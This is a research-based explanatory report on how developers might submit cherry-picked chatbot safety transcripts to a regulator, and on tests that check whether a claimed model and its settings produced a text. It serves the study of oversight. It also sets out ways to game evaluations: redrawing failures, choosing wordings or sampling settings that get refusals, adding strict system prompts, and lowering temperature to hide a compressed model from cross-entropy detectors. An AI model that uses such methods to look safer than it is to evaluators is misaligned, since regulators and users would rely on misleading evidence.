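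A sender with many anecdotes almost certainly has one close to the truth, but even a small difference between its preferences and the reader's can tempt it to choose an extreme one. If extreme anecdotes are sparse, the reader's estimate will be rough even after correcting for that choice. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the reader may then prefer a sender who knows little but shares its preferences to an expert who doesn't, because the expert's larger collection also contains more extreme anecdotes to choose from.

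The anecdotes that Haghtalab and colleagues study are measurements on a continuous scale, so their result doesn't carry over directly to pass/fail transcripts. But a regulator could easily learn more from 20 outputs drawn by a neutral tester than from 20 that the developer picked out of a million. Haghtalab and colleagues also find that a sender who can commit in advance to a selection rule will generally pick the most representative anecdote, whatever the sender's preferences.

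### What 20 clean transcripts are worth

A small calculation shows how much suspicion matters. Suppose the chatbot is either safe, with a failure rate of 1%, or unsafe, with a failure rate of 20%. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, then receives 20 clean transcripts.

If the developer drew exactly 20 outputs and submitted them all, a safe chatbot would produce this bundle with probability 0.99^20, or 81.8%, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. Bayes' rule gives the regulator's new belief that the chatbot is safe:

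0.818 / (0.818 + 0.012) ≈ 98.6%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer redrew every failure until it got a clean output. That developer would always have 20 clean transcripts to submit, whether its chatbot was safe or unsafe. The probability of the bundle is then 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 = 0.873 for a safe chatbot and 0.7 × 0.012 + 0.3 = 0.308 for an unsafe one. The regulator's belief in safety is 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.308), or 74%. If redrawing is certain, both probabilities are 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

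The table adds a milder suspicion and a larger bundle.

| Chance that the developer redrew failures | Belief in safety after 20 clean transcripts | Belief in safety after 200 clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 69% |
| 30% | 74% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A suspicious regulator should find 200 clean transcripts less convincing than 20. Even a safe chatbot would get through 200 draws without a failure only 13% of the time if the developer redrew nothing, so a clean set that large suggests the developer redrew failures. The regulator's estimate of the probability that this happened rises from 30% to 51% after 20 clean transcripts, and to 86% after 200.

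Including an honest failure could even help a developer. If one of the 20 transcripts is a failure, the regulator knows that this developer didn't remove them all. A safe chatbot produces exactly one failure in 20 honest draws 16.5% of the time, and an unsafe one does so 5.8% of the time, so the suspicious regulator's belief in safety should be 74%, the same as after 20 clean transcripts. Including a failure would stop helping once developers who filter their transcripts learned to leave one in, as they do in Gao's model.

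The calculation assumes that developers of safe and unsafe chatbots are equally likely to redraw, but developers of unsafe chatbots have more reason to. If they always redraw and developers of safe chatbots never do, 20 clean transcripts lower a reader's confidence in the chatbot's safety from 50% to 45%.

The example also shows how much the number of draws matters. Suppose the regulator's belief is at 74% and it then learns how many outputs the developer drew. If the developer drew 20, the regulator's belief rises to 98.6%. If the developer drew 25 and the regulator assumes the missing five were failures, its belief drops to about 0.002%.

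### How people judge selected evidence

Real evaluators may not reason like this, even in simple games. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), paid participants in a Montreal laboratory played a game about selective evidence, with coloured bins instead of drug trials.

 

In each round, a computer flipped a virtual coin for each of two bins to make it red or blue. A project was worth 50 points for each red bin. One player, the researcher, chose which bin to reveal and earned money only if the other player, the evaluator, accepted the project. The evaluator could refuse and keep a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points.

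In the first half of each session, researchers chose blindly. In the second half, they saw the colour of one bin before choosing. They could reveal that bin if it was red and switch to the other if it was blue, and they did so 84% of the time.

A project with one red bin showing is worth 75 points on average if the researcher chose blindly, but only 67 if the researcher peeked. An evaluator who could take a fixed sum of 70 instead should therefore accept the project in the first case and refuse it in the second. The evaluators hardly adjusted, accepting 51% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that always used the peeking strategy. Their acceptance rate fell more, from 65% to 46%, but in theory it should have fallen to zero.

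Evaluators also turned down many projects they should have accepted, so gullibility can't be the whole explanation. But their mistakes helped the researchers, who gained from peeking in the 70-point rounds even though theory predicted they would lose. Degan and colleagues estimate that evaluators in those rounds averaged 68.4 points when researchers could peek, less than the 70 they would have earned by always refusing. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), concludes that decision-makers don't account enough for manipulation.

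Farina and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons, in which senders could show at most one piece of evidence in some versions and at most three in others. The pool they chose from held either exactly that many pieces, or 10, or 50. Readers became more sceptical as the pool grew, as they should, but on average they were too optimistic in every version. They knew the size of the pool, so their optimism didn't come from underestimating it. A regulator that learns how many transcripts the submitted ones were chosen from could therefore still give them too much credit.

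Most senders showed the best evidence they had. A minority were more honest than the theory predicts and held back their most flattering evidence when the truth was unfavourable, apparently because they didn't want to deceive.

Farina and colleagues also consider a rule that forces senders to show the maximum number of items. The rule would change little when the pool is large, because senders with plenty of good evidence already show the maximum. Likewise, a regulator that demands 100 transcripts from a developer with 10,000 will probably get 100 clean ones.

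## Experiments on repeated sampling, temperature and system prompts

The failure rates in the regulator's example are invented, but researchers have measured how much real results change with the number of outputs sampled, the wording of a request, the temperature and the system prompt. Most of them used small open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they could control every setting and sample millions of outputs.

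### One answer against 10,000

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of five open models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, without jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training). The researchers collected one greedy answer to each request from each model, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1, almost 16 million answers in all.

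| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests. If a developer left out those five and submitted the rest of the model's greedy answers, it would submit 308 authentic transcripts with no harmful answers. Nearly three quarters of them would come from requests that the model sometimes answers harmfully.

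The second column shows the percentage of requests on which a model failed at least once, not how often it fails. A request on which the model fails once in 14,000 draws has an even chance of being counted, and if the researchers drew 100,000 answers instead, the percentages could rise but not fall. The count is useful if the worry is a determined user who keeps asking, or a product with millions of users, but it is little help in predicting what one user will see on one try.

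Even with only three samples per prompt, the share of responses that are harmful can differ widely from the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response. In *SafeTune*, d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) sent 137 harmful prompts to four very small models, three times each. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, 46.7% of the responses were harmful, but 74.5% of the prompts produced at least one harmful response. A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know which measure it reports.

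The number of draws can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 draws per request it had done so for more. The greedy column gives almost no basis for ranking the last four models, because it records only five, five, three and one harmful answers for them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that public safety datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers rarely report the resulting uncertainty.

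Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how to predict the growth. They assume that each request has its own failure probability and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that have produced no failure is then roughly proportional to

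N^(−α)

where α is small if many requests have failure rates close to zero. Suppose 40% of requests are still clean after 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, about 16% will still be clean after 1,000 attempts, but if α is 0.1, about 32% will be.

Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the share of requests that would produce at least one failure within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their attempts used jailbreaks, so a new attempt could differ in its prompt as well as in the random sampling of the response. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Their method needs the number of failures for each request, which developers don't provide when they filter their transcripts.

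Counting "at least one failure" also counts the judge's mistakes, as Beyer and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then a set of 10,000 safe answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than this here. Even if every answer flagged as harmful in Olmo's row were a false alarm, and false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge would be wrongly flagging only about one safe answer in 50,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, that error rate would produce at least one false alarm on 18% of the requests, well below the 74% that had a flagged answer.

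The judge might be less accurate on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, though. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million outputs and found biases of up to 24% that depended on the model. They recommend checking some outputs by hand, especially when sampling many per prompt.

Beyer and colleagues also object to greedy decoding, which they describe as the dominant setup in research on model robustness. It is convenient and easy to repeat, but chatbots normally sample their answers, so greedy tests use a setting that few users have. Running the same prompt again doesn't help, because greedy decoding is meant to return the same answer each time.

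### Estimating rare failures with fewer draws

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and nearly all the answers from a fairly safe model are harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* therefore uses importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. It draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrects for how much more often that version misbehaves.

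Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. The estimated failure rate from k draws is

(1/k) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

Suppose the real model has one harmful answer, which it gives once in 10,000 draws, and the unsafe version gives the same answer half the time. Someone who drew 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of never seeing it. The unsafe version would produce it about 250 times in 500 draws. Counting each occurrence as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, would give an average of about 0.0001 over all 500 draws, which is the real model's rate.

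To make the unsafe version, the researchers took the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, which earlier work had linked to refusal. Removing part of this difference while the model runs makes refusals rarer. Removing too much makes the unsafe version write things that the real model almost never would, and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, or let the real model take over after the first few tokens, and chose the best combination using a tenth of the requests.

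Estimates from 1,000 draws per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. The researchers report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

The ideal unsafe version would produce only harmful answers, in their original proportions. A developer that discards failures does the reverse, but the regulator can't undo that filtering by the same method. Altering the activations requires the model's weights, and the correction requires the probability of every token under both versions. Transcripts contain neither the weights nor these probabilities. The researchers hope that later methods will need only token probabilities and the ability to write the opening of the model's answer, which would still be more than black-box access.

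### Rewording the request

The same researchers asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to rewrite each request in 25 ways. They didn't ask for wordings that would trick a model. Grok-3 declined to rewrite four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests.

Some of the rewrites changed the failure rate by a factor of more than a thousand. Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 0.02% to 45%.

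These were the worst of 25 rewrites, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. The researchers therefore checked 100 requests by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. Most rewrites stayed close to the original request, though some changed it somewhat (a letter threatening someone's family became a "hostile note").

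A developer could exploit this sensitivity by trying several wordings of each request and choosing the ones its chatbot refuses most reliably. It could then run those wordings at its customers' settings and submit every answer. Telling the regulator how many answers it drew in that final run wouldn't reveal the earlier selection.

The same change to the form of a request can make one model comply with harmful requests less often and another more often. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) compared 300 harmful requests with altered versions of them. One kind of alteration cut harmful compliance from 12% to 0.33% in Gemma 2 9B and raised it from 91% to 98.67% in Mistral 7B. A developer would have to test its own model to find out which form makes it look safest, but such testing takes little effort.

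If an evaluator has estimated failure rates for a random sample of requests, it can say something about requests it hasn't tried. Let F(t) be the share of requests whose failure rate is at most t. The chance that at least one of n new requests has a rate above t is

1 − F(t)^n

If 1% of requests are above t, for example, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new requests will be above t. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested this kind of prediction on the 7,725 rewrites, using a random 30% to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was fairly easy because both parts came from the same pool and probably included rewrites of the same requests. The regulator can't apply the formula to the developer's 100 conversations, because the developer didn't choose them at random from what customers ask.

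### Temperature and other sampling settings

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could get harmful answers from open models just by trying different decoding settings. More recent experiments measure how much each setting matters.

*The Instability of Safety* tests four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, without a system prompt. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B's label changed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. For the other three models, the rate ranged from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0 and from 12.6% to 22.8% at temperature 1.

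The answers became less consistent at higher temperatures, but not more harmful. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, possibly because the models wrote less coherent answers. The low rate is also consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a higher temperature makes a failure less likely if it was already the most likely outcome. Either way, a developer can't rely on a low temperature to reduce its average failure rate.

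A low temperature makes it easier for a developer to choose requests that will go well. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature zero matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. A developer could try each request once at temperature zero, drop the ones that went badly, and expect the rest to go well when it reran them for the regulator.

Some of the inconsistency has little to do with dangerous behavior. Copyright requests were the least stable, with 89.3% of 112 unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. These categories are rough because the author sorted the requests by keyword. Across all settings, the label changed at least once on an average of 24.9% of requests, but only 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal. The judge also gave inconsistent labels to identical responses. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text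 five times at temperature zero for 154 requests, and the judge's labels were mixed on nine of them.

Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer across different seeds on only 17.6% of requests at temperature zero, where the seed shouldn't matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round the results when they add long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. On a shared server, that order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.500 and 0.499, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

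Some engineers consider it a bug when a model answers the same prompt differently each time, and have built systems that always return the same output. Joshi and colleagues think that testing a model this way makes it look safer than it is, because rare harmful answers only show up when someone samples repeatedly. They also point out that once someone finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer from such a system, it will work every time.

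A submitter can adjust the settings automatically. d'Aloisio and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the combination of settings and system prompt that gives the least harmful and most relevant answers. It varies the temperature, the length limit, two rules that exclude unlikely tokens, and a penalty on repetition, and it tries three short system prompts that ask for safe behavior. It scores each combination on five responses, then alters the best ones to make new candidates, for 15 rounds of 20 candidates each.

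The program greatly reduced harmful responses from Qwen3.5 0.8B on both prompts tested. The repetition penalty mattered most, and the best settings made the model more likely to repeat itself. A regulator who asked only about temperature would have missed the effect of the repetition penalty.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the best combinations were chosen using the same scores that are reported for them. If a harmful response appeared half the time whatever the settings, about 3% of combinations, or around nine of the 300 candidates, would still score five out of five by luck. d'Aloisio and colleagues meant their program to make models safer, and it could do that if the developer gave customers the settings it finds. A developer could also use the program only to prepare a submission.

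### Adding a system prompt

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models, using the same user requests throughout. The prompts fell into eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family included vague instructions, explicit instructions, and explicit instructions with a rule for doubtful cases.

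A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for similar problems. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

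d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

measures its reluctance to refuse.

Changing the system prompt mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It fell in all 13 models, from an average of 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d′ (ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones) of 2.4, about average in the experiment, this drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also made the models more inclined to refuse, but had no significant effect on d′. The choice of prompt family affected d′ somewhat, though less consistently.

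A regulator that receives only harmful requests can't calculate FA, so it can't tell whether a chatbot distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or has just been instructed to refuse more. The developer could add a strict system prompt and submit the resulting refusals without showing how many ordinary questions the chatbot also refused. The regulator could detect some of this by asking for answers to harmless requests made under the same system prompt. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one safety prompt led Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, to refuse 43.7% of the harmless requests in one set.

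Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusals rather than harm, so a clarifying question counted the same as a dangerous answer. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105.

Safety instructions sometimes make models less safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests to retrieve material with a tool. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt lowered the rate from 88.9% to 75.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.6% to 43.9% in Qwen-2.5-14B, but raised it from 67.2% to 82.4% in Qwen-2.5-3B. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), where models had to piece together a harmful goal from fragments, a safety prompt improved the safety of all three models tested.

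Leaving out the system prompt can also make a model look safer. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the recommended system message and on 47% without one. A missing system prompt therefore doesn't necessarily make a test stricter, and the regulator needs to know which system prompt customers will have.

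### Selecting answers with a safety judge

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured what best-of-n selection does when the safety judge makes mistakes. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, removed the answers it classified as unsafe. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, then picked the best of the rest, and a different safety judge checked the chosen answer.

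More draws made the chosen answers less safe. With one draw per prompt, the second judge rated 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter as unsafe. With 256 draws, it rated 13.4% of the chosen answers as unsafe. For 1.6% of the chosen answers, only unsafe answers had passed the filter. In most of the unsafe cases, a safe answer had also passed, but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher.

When Wachi and colleagues changed only the reward model, the unsafe share at 256 draws was only 6.8%. The effect therefore depends on how the selector ranks the answers that pass the filter. Wachi and colleagues also prove that if each draw has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores every possible safe answer, the selector picks an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500.

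A developer that lets software choose its most impressive "safe" answers, and doesn't read them, could submit unsafe ones without noticing. A regulator using a different judge might find them. Wachi and colleagues could not be certain which answers were unsafe, because their second judge was another model that also makes mistakes.

### Results for frontier models

The evidence on the most capable models is more limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of the cost they tried only 28 to 30 requests on each, compared with 850 for the open models. When they limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the system prompt still affected c more than d′, but only eight of those requests were unsafe, which is too few to say much about any one model.

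Repeated sampling does elicit harmful answers from larger commercial models. Beyer and colleagues cite experiments by Hughes and colleagues in which frontier models often gave at least one such answer when the researchers simply drew many answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 model card* (2025) reports that the model was less likely to attempt harmful tasks when it had its system prompt. The *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of requests that violated xAI's policy in one mode and 5% in another, according to a separate grading model. The *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests and 0.30 for AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that involve using tools.

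A reported rate of 0.00 may not mean zero, because any rate below 0.5% rounds to it. Olmo-3-7B's result of 0.3% with greedy decoding would also round to 0.00, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests when the researchers repeated each one.

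## Tests of whether the claimed model and settings produced a text

Settings change failure rates so much that the regulator will want to check that the developer's 100 conversations came from the claimed chatbot, run as customers use it. Researchers designed most of the available tests to catch companies that charge for running an openly available model but can save money by secretly running a cheaper one, or a compressed copy that stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A developer seeking approval would more likely substitute a more cautious model, but the tests still apply because they are meant to detect any departure from the claimed model. Which tests the regulator can use depends on what it has besides the text.

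### With only the text

Models have recognisable writing habits, and a trained classifier can often tell which model wrote a text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier classifiers that were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in the same series. Cai, Shi and colleagues then tried to distinguish four models from their own compressed copies. They trained several classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version and tested them on 1,000 more. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing.

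A regulator might therefore be able to use a classifier to detect that another company's model wrote the refusals, but could easily miss a slightly altered version of the developer's own chatbot. Cai and colleagues tested compression but not extra safety training, which could change the style more noticeably.

A chatbot giving its own name in a transcript is weak evidence of which model produced the text. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

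### With live access

An evaluator that can question the chatbot can choose questions that show which model it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method based on one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Most models give similar answers, but each has some unusual answers that it repeats. The method matched 92 of 96 commercial services to the model they claimed to offer. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) similarly compares how often a model gives each possible one-token answer to an everyday question.

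These methods identify the model answering now. The developer could have produced its 100 transcripts last month with a different model, so the regulator also needs a way to compare the transcripts with text from a model it trusts.

### With samples from a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy and one from the model under test. (This is a different Gao from the economist.) They count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If A is the average count for a pair of answers to the same prompt, the distance between the models is

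A(trusted, trusted) + A(tested, tested) − 2 × A(trusted, tested)

For example, suppose each answer is one token long, and the trusted copy refuses 90% of the time and the tested model 50%. Two answers from the trusted copy agree 82% of the time, two from the tested model agree 50% of the time, and one from each agree 50% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.32. If both models refused 90% of the time, the distance would be zero. Real samples vary by chance, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and check how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

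The test used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It also detected additional training more than half the time, even when the training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. This suggests that a developer would have trouble making a chatbot more cautious without changing its other answers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed.

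Cai and colleagues got weaker results. On smaller models, the same test usually detected compression less than 20% of the time. On larger models, its detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy.

The test also needs at least two answers to each prompt from the model under test, and the developer submitted only one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one, but they draw 100 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy. They score an answer by finding each token's rank among the trusted copy's possible next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.

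Next they rank the tested answer's score among the 100 trusted scores. If the models and settings are the same, every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore be spread evenly, and a statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, the same number as in the developer's bundle, so the regulator would need 10,000 answers from its trusted copy.

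Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the averages were between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies, they were between 0.05 and 0.13, and false alarms alone would give about 0.05. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. It also reacted to changes in temperature. They didn't try hidden prompts that ask for caution, which a developer seeking approval would be more likely to use.

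Harmless differences can look like substitution. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test from Gao and colleagues flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to about 21%.

### Allowing for honest differences

Companies that run the claimed model still choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted both tests to tolerate such choices. Neither could then detect a substitute model that wrote 10% of 200 short answers.

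Their own test uses the model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is −log of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For each answer, the test adds up the amounts by which the tokens' surprisals exceed what the model would produce on average, then divides by the standard deviation expected for that sum:

z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

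The auditor doesn't know the temperature, so they choose the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, then count the answers that still have a z above 3. Honest companies' settings shift all the z scores together, and choosing the temperature this way removes most of that shift. A substitute model produces individual answers with high z scores at any temperature. Mei and colleagues ran the real model under 16 to 19 honest configurations to set the cutoff, which came to between five and eight such answers out of 200.

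The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and type of request. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the chance was never above 7%, even with a quarter of the answers substituted. A developer could make a similar substitution by submitting transcripts from a slightly different version of its chatbot.

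This test is designed to check the model regardless of sampling settings, so it also misses most differences in temperature. A developer that lowered the temperature to get more refusals could pass it. System prompts are harder to correct for. One company documented that it added its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues found that the test flagged the company's service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

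### Why an exact rerun usually fails

If the developer also supplies the seed for each transcript, the regulator could try to rerun the chatbot and compare the texts, but an honest transcript will often fail this check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, although greedy decoding should have made them identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two open models and found that none of the greedy answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

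The rounding described earlier causes this, but the chips don't behave randomly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip gives identical results each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The article explains that the rounding varies because servers process more requests together when they are busy (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some models send each token to only a few of their many specialised parts, and in these models other users' text can also affect which parts a token goes to.

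Exact reruns are possible under strict conditions, which most companies don't meet when serving customers. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip (H100) matched in every token and token score. Runs on the older A100 chip gave slightly different scores. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a local model also replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

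### With the weights and the seed

Karvonen and colleagues check each token separately, so they don't need an exact rerun. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on how common software picks tokens. The model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The seed determines all the noise, so anyone who has the seed and the sampling code can reproduce it.

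The earlier chatbot begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a helpful answer with probability 0.1, which correspond to scores of 2.2 and 0. If the seed produces noise of 0.3 for the refusal and 2.6 for the helpful answer, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.5 and 2.6, and the chatbot begins a helpful answer. At temperature 0.5, the same noise counts half as much, so the totals are 2.35 and 1.3, and the chatbot refuses.

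To check a transcript, the regulator would:

1. Obtain the claimed settings and seed, and feed the whole transcript through a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position in one pass and is faster than writing the text again.
2. Add the noise from the seed, multiplied by the claimed temperature, and find the token with the highest total at each position.
3. Subtract the total of the token in the transcript from that highest total. The gap is zero if they are the same token.
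4. Average the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compare the result with averages from honest runs.

In the example, suppose the developer claims temperature 1 but used 0.5. The transcript shows the refusal, while the regulator's calculation favours the helpful answer by 0.1. A gap this small at one token proves little, but gaps add up over many tokens. Because the regulator calculates each token from the preceding text in the transcript, one mismatch doesn't affect the comparison at later tokens.

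Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with different chips and software. In most runs that used the claimed model and settings, at least 98% of tokens matched, though in two setups for Qwen3-30B only 95% and 97% did. Runs with the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, because the context often leaves only one likely next token. The share of matching tokens is therefore misleading unless the regulator knows what share is normal when the claimed model and settings are used.

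The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models, when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. Each number is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered run looks more suspicious than an honest batch. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit compression | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.53 |
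| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.77 |

If the developer's refusals average 100 tokens each, the bundle contains 10,000 tokens. That is plenty to detect a compressed model or a wrong seed, but not a temperature difference of 0.1 when the checker's hardware differs from the original run's. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with 10,000 tokens, the method did no better than chance at detecting that difference across cutoffs with at most 1% false alarms. A few thousand tokens were enough when the checker used the same chips and software as the original run. A drop in temperature from 1 to 0.2 should be much easier to detect because it changes the chosen token far more often, but they didn't test that.

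A result for all 10,000 tokens is an average over the 100 transcripts, so it might barely change if the developer had altered only two or three of them. The regulator should therefore also check each transcript separately.

Checking a greedy transcript requires no seed, because sampling noise has no effect at temperature zero. But the check only helps if customers also use greedy decoding. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could run the claimed model at temperature zero and a worse one at every other temperature.

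The biggest obstacle is that the method needs the model's weights and exact sampling procedure, which only the developer has for most commercial chatbots. The regulator would need access to both, or some way to trust the developer's own run of the check, such as secure hardware.

### Why the seed matters

A regulator without the seed could still calculate the average surprisal of the submitted tokens and compare it with the average for honest runs. This simpler check, called cross-entropy, detected the small temperature change on mismatched hardware better than Token-DiFR did. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which raises average surprisal.

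For the same reason, a developer can adjust the temperature to hide the use of a 4-bit copy of the model. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Qwen3-8B, honest text had an average surprisal of 0.38, and text from a 4-bit copy had 0.40. Lowering the copy's temperature to 0.89 reduced its average to 0.37, close to the honest value. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of adjustment reduced cross-entropy detectors almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

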